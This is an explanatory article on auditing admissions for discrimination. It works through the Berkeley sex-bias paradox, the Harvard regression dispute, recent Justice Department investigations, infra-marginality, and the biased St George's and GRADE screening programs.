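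In the original example, a department of "machismatics" admits half of its applicants of each sex and a department of "social warfare" admits a third. Most men apply to the first and most women to the second, so the pooled rates are 45% for men and 38% for women although both departments treat the sexes alike. Kruskal added a variable that the records lack, the applicant's state of residence. In his version, both departments admit all men from within the state and all women from outside it, and reject everyone else. Applying that rule to the original figures gives these counts:

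| Applicants | From the state | From elsewhere | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machismatics, men | 200, all admitted | 200, all rejected | 50% |
| Machismatics, women | 100, all rejected | 100, all admitted | 50% |
| Social warfare, men | 50, all admitted | 100, all rejected | 33% |
| Social warfare, women | 300, all rejected | 150, all admitted | 33% |

Changing the sex on any of these 1,200 applications would reverse its decision, yet men and women have the same admission rate within each department. The policy also harms women on balance. Because 650 of the applicants live in the state, the departments would admit 54% of the pool if everyone applied as a man and 46% if everyone applied as a woman.

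No real committee follows such a rule, but a milder version would distort the figures in the same way. Kruskal doubted that any study of existing records could exonerate a university. He contrasted such studies with a randomized experiment, such as one using fake application forms. Correspondence tests are based on this idea.

Bickel replied that adjusting for department differs from adjusting for residence, because a department makes decisions while residence is a criterion it might use. He also asked what people mean by bias. His distinction is a good reason to examine departments one at a time, since someone in each is accountable for its decisions. But it does not resolve the problem in the example, where both departments discriminate and both pass when examined separately.

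### Department as a mediator

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal inference, drew the problem as a diagram. In it, an applicant's sex affects the decision indirectly through a mediator, the department they apply to. Sex may also affect the decision directly, if a committee treats men and women differently. Comparing applicants within a department is meant to block the indirect path and leave only the direct one.

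Pearl and Mackenzie consider the direct path the right target for a claim of discrimination. They cite a 1996 ruling in which a federal appeals court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way toward a person of another race or sex with everything else unchanged. On that view, Bickel's team made the right comparison, as long as no unmeasured factor influences both where people apply and whether they get in.

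That condition does not hold in Kruskal's example. In the social warfare department, a third of the men and two thirds of the women come from within the state, so comparing men and women within the department no longer compares similar applicants. Differences in academic preparation could have the same effect at a real university, as in department A. Pearl and Mackenzie use the term "Mediation Fallacy" for the mistake of comparing people who chose the same department and treating the result as if someone had assigned applicants to departments.

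Even a perfect estimate of the direct path from sex to admission would leave open whether the indirect path, through department choice, was fair. Bickel and colleagues wrote that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" toward more crowded and less well-funded fields. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) notes that retellings of the case often omit this, and that the result can still be judged unfair because of what shaped women's choices. A causal diagram can show that the gap runs through department choice, but it cannot settle whether that is fair, as *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out.

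The number of places in each field matters as much as the applicants' choices. At Berkeley, departments that required more mathematics tended to be easier to enter. Bickel and colleagues suggest that applicants without the mathematics crowded into other fields, and that students in the humanities and social sciences took longer to finish, which left fewer places for new students.

If the six large departments had divided the same total number of places in proportion to their applications, and each had treated men and women alike, both sexes would have had an admission rate of about 39% without anyone changing where they applied. Pearl and Mackenzie argue that the forces that pushed women away from technical fields were outside Berkeley's control, and so were not discrimination by the university. That is convincing for what happened in schools and families, but less so for the number of places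 in each department, over which a university has at least some say. An auditor needs the raw gap to judge how places were allocated, because adjusting for department removes the effect of that allocation.

### Where path-specific tests change the verdict

Later researchers turned the distinction between paths into formal definitions of fairness. Pearl's version is the natural direct effect. It imagines that every woman keeps her choice of department but writes "male" on the form. If nothing unmeasured affects both choice and decision, the effect on women's admission rate is a weighted sum:

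direct effect = sum over departments of (men's rate − women's rate) × share of women who applied there

Across the six departments, 30.3% of women were admitted, and the figure would have been the same if each department had admitted them at its rate for men. If the men had instead been admitted at each department's rate for women, their overall rate would have risen from 44.5% to 51.5%, because so many of them applied to department A, which admitted women at a higher rate. Including the result from the pooled weights, the same table gives three defensible adjusted gaps: 0, 4 and 7 points in favor of women.

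The net difference of zero also hides differences between departments that cancel out. If each department had admitted women at the same rate as men, women would have lost about 34 places in departments A, B, D and F and gained about 34 in C and E. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* warns of this weakness.

Other definitions of fairness lead to different conclusions. Counterfactual fairness, a demanding definition, requires that an applicant would have had the same chance of admission if they had been of the other sex, even if they would then have applied to a different department. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* proves that, in this setting, the definition implies equal overall admission rates, so Berkeley does not meet it. A path-specific variant holds the department fixed and requires only equal rates within departments.

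*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* describes the 1975 analysis as finding too little evidence to conclude that Berkeley failed the weaker requirement, but the original results are less clear-cut. When Bickel and colleagues combined the tests from 85 departments, ignoring whether the imbalance favored men or women, the probability of so much imbalance by chance was 29 in 1,000 by one method and 6 in 10,000 by another. Some departments probably treated men and women differently, or had male and female applicants who differed in quality, and the imbalance mostly favored women.

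The verdict changes again once the analysis allows for an unmeasured variable of Kruskal's kind. Even then, a world in which sex has no direct effect on decisions imposes a limit on the data. For every department:

share of all men who applied there and got in + share of all women who applied there and were turned down ≤ 1

The same must hold with the sexes swapped. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* tests these limits on the six departments by drawing a million sets of rates compatible with the data, all of which fell within the limits. It concludes that the fairness of the decisions is "undecidable" from the available records.

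Passing this test does not rule out discrimination, because with these application patterns no set of admissions decisions could have failed it. Department C received applications from 12% of the men and 32% of the women, the highest combined share of any department. Even if C had admitted every man and rejected every woman, its sum would have been only 0.44. The same paper gives a formula for the range in which a department's direct effect must lie. For C, the effect of being a woman could be anything from −81 to +74 points.

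Narrowing such a range takes either more data or a stronger assumption. In *Are University Admissions Academically Fair?*, Bhattacharya, Kanaya and Stevens (2016) assume that applicants with better recorded qualifications would, on average, also look stronger to admission tutors on what the records omit. Under that assumption, an auditor can tell which group faces the higher admission standard without the missing information. The auditor has to defend the assumption for the college in question, because nothing in the records can confirm it.

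### Choosing subgroups for a present-day model

Auditors of an admissions model need a reason for each way they break down the data, because almost any gap will shrink under some split. The Berkeley case is usually cited as a reason to break data down before alleging bias. Splitting by department made sense there because each department had its own committee and its own places. A college that ranks all applicants on one list has no such units. If its model gives lower scores to applicants who name nursing as their intended subject, most of whom are women, comparing applicants within each subject would hide how the model lowers women's chances.

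Adjusting for a category that the system itself creates is even more misleading. Suppose a model shortlists 60% of men and 40% of women, and staff admit half of the shortlisted applicants of each sex and nobody else. Admission rates are equal among shortlisted applicants, but the college admits 30% of all men who apply and 20% of all women, and the model produced the entire difference. Auditors should report the raw gap beside any adjusted one, and state which group's application pattern they used to weight the adjusted figure.

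A gap in a single subgroup can also be due to chance. Department B had 25 women applicants, so the margin of error around its 5-point gap is about 19 points either way. Testing many subgroups makes false alarms more likely. The Berkeley department with the strongest apparent bias against women had a result that chance would produce 69 times in 100,000. But Bickel and colleagues had looked at 85 departments, and the chance that at least one would look that bad was about 57 in 1,000.

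To get larger numbers, they also pooled five years of records for each department. Two of 94 units had admitted notably fewer women than expected, one 16 fewer and the other 40 fewer. In one of them, a drive to recruit minority students had probably lowered the share of women temporarily, because most of the minority students admitted were men. An auditor with data on sex but not race would have seen the shortfall but not this likely explanation.

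## Harvard and the federal cases of 2026: which differences to adjust for

Adjusting for academic records made a gap appear in Harvard's admission rates, the opposite of what adjusting for department did at Berkeley. Among applicants who were not recruited athletes and had no family or donor ties, Harvard admitted 5.13% of Asian Americans and 4.89% of white applicants to its classes of 2014 to 2019. But the Asian American applicants had stronger grades and test scores on average. In the top tenth of applicants on an index of grades and scores, Harvard admitted 12.7% of the Asian Americans and 15.3% of the white applicants.

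These figures became public through a lawsuit. Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA), a group that opposes the use of race in admissions, sued Harvard in 2014, alleging among other things that the college discriminated against Asian Americans. Two economists analyzed the same admissions records. Peter Arcidiacono of Duke University, working for SFFA, found a penalty against Asian American applicants, while David Card of Berkeley, working for Harvard, found no evidence of one.

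*Rebuttal Report of David Card, Ph.D* (Card, 2018) answered Arcidiacono's criticisms before the trial. *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022) set out the plaintiffs' analysis after it. Kinsler had also worked for SFFA as a consultant, so both accounts come from people who took part in the case.

### One set of records, two estimates

Both experts used logistic regression, which adds up an applicant's characteristics with suitable weights and turns the total, Z, into a chance of admission:

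chance of admission = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Z))

To measure the effect of being Asian American, Arcidiacono and Card each compared every Asian American applicant's chance of admission with the chance their model predicted for a white applicant with the same file, then averaged the differences. The average in Arcidiacono's preferred model is −1.02 percentage points, about a fifth of these applicants' 5.19% chance of admission. In Card's model it is −0.05 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

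An average effect of one percentage point can include much larger effects on strong candidates. In the model of Arcidiacono and colleagues, the bottom half of Asian American applicants lose almost nothing because they have almost no chance of admission, while the top tenth lose 6.2 percentage points. An Asian American man with a 25% chance of admission, from a family that Harvard does not consider disadvantaged, would have a 35% chance if he were white.

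The table shows how the estimate from Arcidiacono's model changes when an analyst adopts one of Card's choices. ALDC stands for athletes, legacies (children of alumni), applicants on a dean's or director's list of special interest, and children of faculty and staff.

| Change to Arcidiacono's model | Estimated effect of being Asian American, in points |
|---|---|
| No change | −1.02 |
| Add the personal rating | −0.54 |
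| Add parental occupation and intended career | −0.75 |
| Add ALDC applicants | about −0.8 to −0.9 |
| Fit each year separately | nearly unchanged |
| Card's preferred model | −0.05 |

Card calculates that his main changes together remove 92% of the effect. Including the personal rating removes the most, and the dispute over it is also the hardest to settle.

### The personal rating: a legitimate factor or a biased one?

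Harvard's admissions officers scored applicants for personal qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness, usually without meeting them. Suppose two colleges use a rating like this. At both, 30% of white applicants and 20% of Asian American applicants with the same academic record receive a high rating, and a high rating raises the chance of admission by 20 percentage points. Both colleges then admit white applicants at a rate 2 percentage points higher than Asian American applicants with the same record. Adjusting for the rating removes the gap.

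At one college, the ratings are accurate, because the applicants' essays and letters really do differ. An auditor who leaves out the rating will wrongly report discrimination. This is omitted variable bias, and in a simple linear model its size is a product:

bias = effect of the omitted factor on admission × difference in that factor between otherwise similar applicants

Here that is 20 points × 0.10, or 2 points.

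At the other college, 30% of both groups deserve a high rating, but readers rate some Asian Americans lower than they deserve. The 2-point gap is then real discrimination, and an auditor who adjusts for the rating will miss it. Jung and colleagues call this error included variable bias. The two colleges' databases look the same, so the auditor has to find out how readers decide the ratings.

Excluding ALDC applicants, 21.3% of white applicants and 17.6% of Asian Americans at Harvard received one of the two best personal ratings. In the top academic tenth, 29.6% of white applicants, 22.2% of Asian Americans and 47% of African Americans did. Arcidiacono and colleagues argue that race influenced the rating. Asian Americans scored about as well as white applicants, or better, on most other ratings. Alumni who interviewed applicants in person gave good personal scores to 50.3% of Asian Americans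 and 49.9% of white applicants. At the University of North Carolina, which also rates personal qualities, a similar analysis found no difference between the two groups.

Card replies that a statistical model of the personal rating lacks much of the information the readers used, including the essays and the full text of recommendation letters. He also accuses Arcidiacono of a double standard. Arcidiacono attributes Asian Americans' unexplained advantage on the academic and extracurricular ratings to strengths missing from the data, but attributes their unexplained disadvantage on the personal rating to bias.

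The online appendices to *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* give a reason for treating the ratings differently. As the analysts add more variables, the unexplained racial differences in the academic and extracurricular ratings shrink, as one would expect if they reflected missing information. But the differences grow in the personal rating, and also in the overall rating, in which Harvard openly allowed readers to consider race.

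This argument depends on the assumption that a group with stronger recorded qualifications is also stronger on what the records omit. Bhattacharya and colleagues make a similar assumption, which is easier to defend for academic achievement than for kindness. Some of the Harvard data also support Card. In the top academic tenth, readers also gave white applicants better ratings for their counselors' and teachers' letters, with the largest gap, 6.3 points, on counselors' letters. Part of the difference in personal ratings could therefore come from what the letters contained. But in the plaintiffs' model of the personal rating, which adjusts for the letter ratings, treating Asian Americans as white would still raise their share of good personal ratings from 17.8% to 21.6%.

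Card's evidence that white applicants had stronger non-academic records depends partly on the disputed choices. In his rebuttal report, Card ranks applicants on an index of all the non-academic factors that improved their chances of admission. The top tenth of the index includes 12.0% of white applicants and 7.8% of Asian Americans. When he removes the preferences for ALDC applicants and the personal rating, the shares become 10.6% and 9.4%, and the gap shrinks by almost three quarters.

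Card also replaced the profile ratings with those Arcidiacono's model predicts when it ignores race, and still found no significant penalty. Arcidiacono and colleagues object that he replaced the academic and extracurricular ratings too, discarding information that favored Asian Americans. They add that a significant penalty appears if one drops the personal rating and keeps all of Card's other choices. Whether Card's model shows a significant penalty therefore depends on including the personal rating, whereas in Arcidiacono's model about half the penalty remains after adjusting for it.

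### Athletes, legacies, occupations and years

Arcidiacono left out ALDC applicants because Harvard treated them differently. In the bottom tenth on academic measures, Harvard rejected every white and Asian American applicant who was not ALDC, but it admitted more than 6% of white applicants who were legacies, had donor connections or were children of staff. A model that gives grades the same weight for everyone will give inaccurate estimates for both ALDC and other applicants. The online appendices show mathematically that leaving some competitors out need not distort the estimate, because competition for places affects the remaining applicants through the standard they have to meet. Both experts also left out foreign applicants, who competed for the same places.

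Card sees no evidence of a separate process for ALDC applicants and asks why a college biased against Asian Americans would spare those whose parents are alumni. Among legacies, he estimates an Asian American advantage of 3.1 points. He takes this as a sign that unrecorded differences can push the estimate in either direction, not that Harvard favored Asian American legacies. A negative estimate for other applicants would then be weaker evidence of bias.

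More than 97% of Asian American applicants had no ALDC status, so the estimate for applicants without that status is the relevant one for most of them. However, neither model counts the preference for ALDC applicants as part of the gap. Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom found in *Legacy and Athlete Preferences at Harvard* that over 43% of the white students Harvard admitted were ALDC, compared with less than 16% of the Asian Americans, and that roughly three quarters of the white ALDC students would have been rejected without the preference. ALDC status is a mediator, so an audit of the preference should not adjust for it.

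Parental occupation was coded differently from year to year. The number of fathers coded as unemployed fell from 1,300 for the class of 2017 to 5 for the class of 2018, which no change in the economy could explain. Card still includes the variable because officers considered it when reading files and because it is the most detailed measure of family circumstances in the database. He allows the effect of each occupation to differ by year, and he got the same result when he merged the unstable categories. The dispute over occupation matters less than the one over the personal rating, because adding occupation and intended career to Arcidiacono's model still leaves a significant penalty of 0.75 points.

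Using one model for all six years or a separate model for each barely affects the average. Card fits each year separately because applicants for one class do not compete with applicants for another. Arcidiacono combines the years because Harvard admits only about 2,000 students a year, which is few for a model with over 200 variables. Card's yearly estimates are slightly negative in three years and slightly positive in three. When Arcidiacono and colleagues refit his original yearly models without ALDC applicants, the estimates were negative in every year except the last, the only year in which Harvard chose its class after SFFA had sued.

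A smaller dispute concerns disadvantaged applicants, to whom Harvard gave a weaker preference if they were African American or Hispanic. A model that assumes being disadvantaged helps everyone equally understates how much it should help Asian Americans, who are more likely than white applicants to be disadvantaged. This makes the estimated penalty smaller. When Card allowed for the difference, he found a slightly more negative but still insignificant effect. Harvard's own research office had allowed for it in its internal models, which also included the personal rating and ALDC applicants, and each showed a significant Asian American penalty.

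Card's rebuttal report puts the standard error of estimates like his at about 0.15 points, so the margin of error is about 0.3 points either way. If his model is right, the data rule out a penalty of a full point but not one of a third of a point.

The trial judge, Allison Burroughs, accepted Card's treatment of ALDC applicants and ruled for Harvard in 2019. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2023 because Harvard openly considered race in admissions. The Court did not choose between the two regressions. The preferences for other groups were much larger than the disputed penalty. *What the Students for Fair Admissions Cases Reveal about Racial Preferences* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022) estimates that African American applicants without ALDC status were over four times as likely to get into Harvard as they would have been if it had treated them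 as white.

### A study of 292,795 applicants

The Harvard records cover one college. *The Disparate Impacts of College Admissions Policies on Asian American Applicants* (Grossman, Tomkins and colleagues, 2023) uses 685,709 applications from 292,795 Asian American and white students to a group of selective US colleges from 2015–16 to 2019–20. The data came from a national application platform that does not record whom the colleges admitted. The researchers therefore counted a student as admitted only if the student's high school sent the final transcript to one of the colleges in the study, since the transcript's destination usually shows where a student planned to enroll.

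By this measure, the colleges admitted 12% of white applicants, 16% of East Asian, 10% of South Asian and 8% of Southeast Asian applicants. At the same test scores, all three Asian groups had lower admission rates than white applicants. Among applicants who scored 34 out of 36 on the ACT, a standard admissions test, 16% of white and 9% of South Asian applicants got in.

The researchers then fitted nine regressions with different sets of variables, and the table gives the results of seven as odds ratios. The odds are the chance of admission divided by the chance of rejection. A ratio of 1 means that an applicant has the same odds as a white applicant with the same recorded characteristics.

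| Variables in the model | South Asian | Southeast Asian | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year and colleges applied to | 0.66 | 0.64 | 1.11 |
| Also SAT or ACT scores | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Also grades, other exams and activities | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Also gender and family background | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| The row above plus legacy status | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Location and high school instead of legacy status | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
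| Everything recorded | 0.70 | 1.02 | 0.90 |

The model that includes scores, grades and activities gives a ratio of 0.72 for all Asian American applicants together. If a white applicant had a 12% chance, an Asian American applicant with a similar record would have about a 9% chance, and a South Asian applicant about 6.5%.

Legacy status explains part of the gap. Applicants with a parent who attended one of these colleges were more than twice as likely to get in as others with the same test score. High-scoring white applicants were about three times as likely to be legacy applicants as East or Southeast Asians, and almost six times as likely as South Asians. Geography explains another part, because the colleges appear to admit fewer applicants from states where a large share of applicants are Asian American. Once the model includes all the controls, the gap disappears for Southeast Asians,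 but South Asians still have 30% lower odds of admission.

A 1990 federal investigation of Harvard, which Grossman and colleagues mention, found that Asian Americans were less likely to be admitted than white applicants with similar qualifications. The gap largely disappeared when the investigators left out athletes and legacies, but in Arcidiacono's analysis, leaving them out makes the gap slightly larger. An auditor therefore can't assume that a given adjustment will always move the gap in the same direction.

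The transcript method is accurate about enrollment. In a check against national records, 97% of the students it identified had enrolled at one of the colleges, and it identified 91% of all those who had. It is weaker at inferring admission from enrollment. If the colleges admitted 12% of applicants from each of two groups, but 11% of applicants from one group and 9% from the other enrolled, the study would show a gap even though the admission rates were equal. A method that allows for admitted students going elsewhere gave similar results, but it still assumes that similar applicants of different races are equally likely to accept an offer.

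The study also lacks essays, letters and interview ratings, so omitted variable bias remains possible. Grossman and colleagues share some of Arcidiacono's concerns about the personal rating, which they consider more subjective than academic ratings and more open to racial bias. They also stress that a gap between Asian American and white applicants is separate from affirmative action, since a college could have treated these two groups alike while still favoring others.

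### The federal government looks for gaps

Since the 2023 ruling, the federal government has used admissions statistics to look for colleges that still consider race. In August 2025 President Trump told the Education Department to collect more admissions data. In a new survey, the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement, the department asks colleges to report applicants, admitted students and enrolled students by race and sex, along with their grades and test scores. *DOJ: Duke Law illegally used race in consideration for admission* (FOX 13 Seattle, 2026) reports that a judge had blocked the effort to collect this data by August 2026, so auditors can't count on having complete national data.

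The Justice Department has also investigated individual schools. In May 2026, after a yearlong investigation, it announced that the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) medical school had discriminated in favor of Black and Hispanic applicants. UCLA denied breaking the law. In June, the department opened 15 more investigations into medical schools that it did not name. Higher Ed Dive's *The colleges facing DOJ accusations of racial discrimination in admissions* (2026), a tracker published on August 31, counts findings against five medical schools and one law school, most recently at George Washington University. Findings against the law schools of UC Berkeley and UCLA followed in September and October.

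These findings are the department's own conclusions, not court rulings. Higher Ed Dive reports that in each case in the tracker, the department sought a voluntary agreement and threatened to sue if that failed. The findings allege intentional discrimination, so the department combines statistics with internal documents. The statistics differ greatly in what they can show.

At Yale's medical school, the Justice Department compared applicants with similar academic records. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads its Civil Rights Division, wrote in a post quoted by the conservative site Twitchy (2026) that a Black applicant was 29 times more likely to get an interview than an Asian applicant with equally strong academics. Her figure could compare either chances or odds. If it compares chances, an Asian applicant's chance can't be above about 3.4%, since 29 times that is about 100%. If it compares odds, an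 Asian applicant with a 10% chance would correspond to a Black applicant with a 76% chance, which is less than eight times as high. Either difference would be very large, but an auditor would need to know which one the department found.

The department also compared applicants with similar credentials at Duke's law school. Among these applicants, Black and Hispanic applicants had substantially higher admission rates than white and Asian applicants, according to ABC7 Los Angeles (2026), in *DOJ: Duke Law intentionally discriminated based on race in admissions*. The department argues that the school used essays and first-generation status as substitutes for race.

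The Justice Department's letter to Duke quotes internal documents as evidence of intent. Two of them date from July 2022 and May 2023, before the Harvard ruling, when colleges could still lawfully consider race. A plan for admissions after the ruling is more relevant. Administrators discussed favoring applicants committed to the rule of law, partly because this might help diversity. But a law school has obvious reasons to value that commitment regardless of its effect on diversity. Admissions data can show whether the criterion changes the racial makeup of a class, but not why the school adopted it.

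In the UCLA law school case, the Justice Department cited a weaker statistic, that admitted Black applicants had a lower mean score on the LSAT, the law school admission test, than admitted white applicants (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Justice Department finds UCLA law school illegally used race in admissions*). The department concluded that the school had discriminated against white and Asian students in three incoming classes, and Dhillon said the school's academic standard varied with an applicant's skin color. The department also alleged that staff had coached applicants on revealing their race in essays. A statement quoted in response described a "comprehensive, merit-based review process" that considers each applicant's achievements and experiences.

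### Why averages among admitted students mislead

A difference in mean scores between two groups does not show that a school held them to different admissions standards. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply to a law school that admits everyone who scores at least 165 and nobody else.

| Score | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 400 | 700 |
| 165 | 200 | 180 |
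| 170 | 200 | 90 |
| 175 | 200 | 30 |
| Mean score of those admitted | 170 | 167.5 |

The school applies one cutoff to everyone, yet the students it admits from group B score 2.5 points lower on average than those from group A. This is because more of group A's applicants are far above the cutoff, which raises that group's average. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. Only the marginal applicants, those close to the cutoff, show where it lies, but the average also includes everyone well above it. Becker's test of later success has the same flaw.

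In this example, the school could equalize the means only by treating applicants with the same score differently. To raise group B's mean to 170, it would have to reject 150 of the 180 group B applicants who scored 165, while still admitting everyone in group A with that score.

Arcidiacono and colleagues report that, among applicants without ALDC status, the Asian Americans whom Harvard admitted averaged 0.91 on a standardized academic index, compared with 0.76 for the white students it admitted. A single standard could have produced a gap among those admitted, because Asian American applicants as a whole also scored higher, averaging 0.42 compared with 0.19 for white applicants. By the reasoning in the UCLA case, however, the gap alone would show that Harvard demanded more of Asian Americans.

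### What comparisons at the same score can show

An auditor can avoid the problem by including rejected applicants and comparing admission rates at each score. In the example, everyone in both groups who scored 165 got in. If the school had set a higher cutoff for group B, the rates at 165 would differ. The claims about Yale and Duke are therefore more informative than the UCLA averages. A national file counting applicants and admissions by race and score range would allow the same comparison for many colleges.

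Real schools consider more than scores, so a gap in admission rates at the same score could come from a factor missing from the data. An auditor can calculate how strong that factor would have to be, using a limit that the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues worked out in 1959 during the debate over whether smoking causes lung cancer. If one group's admission rate is R times the other's, a single yes-or-no trait can explain the whole difference only if it is at least R times as common in the favored group and multiplies the chance of admission by at least R.

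In the top academic tenth of Harvard applicants, the white admission rate was 1.2 times the Asian American rate. A trait that helps applicants get in and is only slightly more common among white applicants could explain that gap, which is why Arcidiacono and Card needed hundreds of variables and still disagreed. The African American rate in the same tenth was 56%, 4.4 times the Asian American rate. Such a trait is unlikely to explain this larger gap, because few traits are more than four times as common in one group of top students as in another, and Harvard acknowledged that it gave weight to race.

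If Yale's figure of 29 is a ratio of admission chances, a single trait would have to be at least 29 times as common among Black applicants as among Asian applicants with the same academic record to explain it alone. Several traits with smaller differences might together explain it, but the school would have to name them and show from its files that they mattered equally for applicants of every race.

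A California school might point to the measures that the state's public universities adopted to increase diversity after voters banned affirmative action in the 1990s. The University of California told the Supreme Court that these measures were race-neutral, as Hollingsworth notes. If a law school favors applicants from poor families, Black applicants may have higher admission rates at a given LSAT score because more of them qualify for that preference. An auditor with the files could compare applicants with the same score and family income. If the gap closes, the preference for poor families accounts for it, and the remaining question is whether the school adopted that preference for its own sake or as a substitute for race.

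## St George's Hospital Medical School: a program that copied past selectors

In the Harvard case, two experts with the same records disagreed about how much being Asian American counted against an applicant. At St George's Hospital Medical School in London, the penalties were numbers in a computer program, which by 1982 did all the initial screening for interviews. The program penalized applicants 15 points for a non-European name and 3 points, on average, for being a woman. The Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's Race Relations Act, reported on the case in 1988.

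Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and one of its selectors, began writing the program in the 1970s to save time and, he hoped, to remove inconsistencies between selectors. Selectors turned down about three quarters of applicants on the written form alone and made offers to about 70% of those they interviewed, so the first reading largely decided who got in. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen studied how he and his colleagues sorted the forms and designed the program to do the same. When the program and the selectors graded the same applicants in 1979, they agreed 90 to 95% of the time.

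The application form did not ask about race, but the program used surname and place of birth to class each applicant as Caucasian or non-Caucasian, according to *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988). The program used these proxies explicitly. In other cases, auditors often have to search for proxy variables that a model has picked up unnoticed.

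The school may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of its roughly 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or origin. It interviewed about 500, so the penalties may have affected who got about one interview in eight.

### How staff found the weights

William Evans, a junior administrator, warned in 1984 that the program discriminated. *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) quotes an internal memo in which Evans's manager wanted the matter kept quiet "lest Dr Collier should hear of it". Joe Collier was a senior lecturer at the school who had worked on discrimination for years. Other staff had noticed the program's rules on names and birthplaces during an internal review. IEEE Spectrum reports that Franglen assured them the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference.

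In November 1986 Collier asked Evans, who was entering applications, to mark one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19. Evans then marked the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian, and the score rose to 37. High scores counted against applicants, so the first version would have earned an interview and the second a rejection. The 18-point difference equals the two penalties added together. Collier had in effect run a correspondence test on the program. He told Franglen that the program was illegal, and Franglen replied that it used to be worse.

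Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist, reported the program to the commission. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports that St George's said it had no idea the program took account of race. That claim is hard to reconcile with Evans's warning and the internal review. The commission found the school guilty of discrimination but did not serve a formal notice on it, and the school offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected. A major criticism of the staff, according to Lowry and Macpherson, was that many did not know what the program contained and those who did failed to report the bias.

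### Why the student body raised no alarm

St George's had a better record on race than most London medical schools. In a survey by Collier and Burke of students who took their final examinations between 1982 and 1984, about 12% of those at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Those students applied before the program took over the screening, so the 12% reflects the choices of the human selectors whom Franglen imitated. Black and Asian students also seemed well represented in later years.

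A group's share of students does not show whether its members were admitted at the same rate as other applicants. Suppose 2,000 people apply for 150 places, and 18 of the successful applicants, or 12%, have non-European names. If 240 applicants have such names, their admission rate is 7.5%, the same as everyone else's, and the school would pass an audit of outcomes. If 480 do, their rate is 3.8%, against 8.7% for everyone else. Nobody could tell which case applied to St George's, because neither the school nor the national admissions service recorded applicants' ethnic origin.

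Equal admission rates would not have shown that the program was fair, because many of the applicants it marked down got in by another route. In Britain, applicants without a place when their exam results arrive can apply for unfilled places through a process called clearing. At St George's, 37% of non-Caucasian entrants came through clearing, compared with 11% of Caucasians. Younge explains that these students got the grades they needed, which hid the effect of the screening. If non-Caucasians made up 12% of all entrants, they were only about 9% of those who came through the main round and 31% of those who came through clearing. An auditor who counted all entrants together would have missed this difference.

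Interview rates would have shown the penalty's effect much more clearly. If 480 applicants had non-European names and 60 of them lost an interview because of the penalty, their interview rate would have fallen from, say, 25% to 12.5%. An audit of outcomes can therefore detect bias in a program like this one if the auditors examine the stage where the program acts and know the origin of every applicant. The commission recommended adding a question on racial origin to the application form, and the national admissions services began monitoring applicants by race in 1990.

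Researchers soon used such data to test for discrimination without access to a selection program. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to the UK's 28 medical schools in 1990. Ethnic minority applicants were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.74), after adjustment for qualifications and some other factors. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. If the gap came from unrecorded differences between white and minority applicants, origin should have been the better predictor. The result therefore suggests that selectors responded to names, as the program at St George's did.

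### What the 90 to 95% agreement proved

The 1979 trial showed that the program imitated the selectors at St George's well, and administrators took this as proof that it could replace them. But the trial could not show whether the selectors had treated applicants fairly, because it used their decisions as the standard.

Suppose the selectors interview 500 of 2,000 applicants and reject 60 good candidates because of their names. A program that copies every decision would match the selectors 100% of the time. A program that didn't penalize names would interview those 60 and reject 60 others to make room. Its decisions would differ on 120 applicants, so it would match the selectors 94% of the time. The fairer program scores lower, but 94% is still within the range that Franglen reported.

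Franglen modified the program until it matched the selectors closely, so if they marked down foreign names, a rule that did the same would have improved the match. The program also applied its penalties in every relevant case, whereas some human selectors may have ignored names. Greater consistency, one of Franglen's aims, could therefore have hurt applicants whose forms would otherwise have gone to a fair selector.

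Lowry and Macpherson conclude that the program only reflected bias that already existed. The agreement figure makes this plausible, but it does not measure the selectors' bias exactly. A penalty on names could also have stood in for something that the selectors noticed on the form but the program did not record. Poor English is the obvious candidate, but Lowry and Macpherson reject it because everyone who applied through the national form would have had a good command of the language.

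### GRADE at the University of Texas

Computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin later built a statistical version of the same idea. Their department received more doctoral applications than its faculty could read in full. *GRADE* (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013) describes a model trained on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012, each labeled with whether the committee had admitted the applicant. The inputs included grades, test scores, previous universities, research area and the words in recommendation letters. The model estimated the chance that the committee would admit a new applicant and converted it to a score from 0 to 5.

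In 2013 the model sorted 588 applicants into 27 likely admissions, 148 possible ones and 413 likely rejections. Only the middle group automatically got a full review, which took about 20 minutes. For the others, a reader checked the model's score and did a full review only if they disagreed. A check took a practiced reader about a fifth as long as a full review. Under the old system, every file had received at least two full reviews. The developers estimated that GRADE cut reviewing time by 74%.

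GRADE predicted 87.1% of the committee's decisions correctly, close to the agreement at St George's. The committee admitted only 92 of the 588 applicants, so a program that rejected everyone would have been right 84.4% of the time, making 92 errors to GRADE's roughly 76. Waters and Miikkulainen acknowledge that the accuracy figure means little by itself and stress that the model was much better at identifying applicants the committee would reject than those it would admit.

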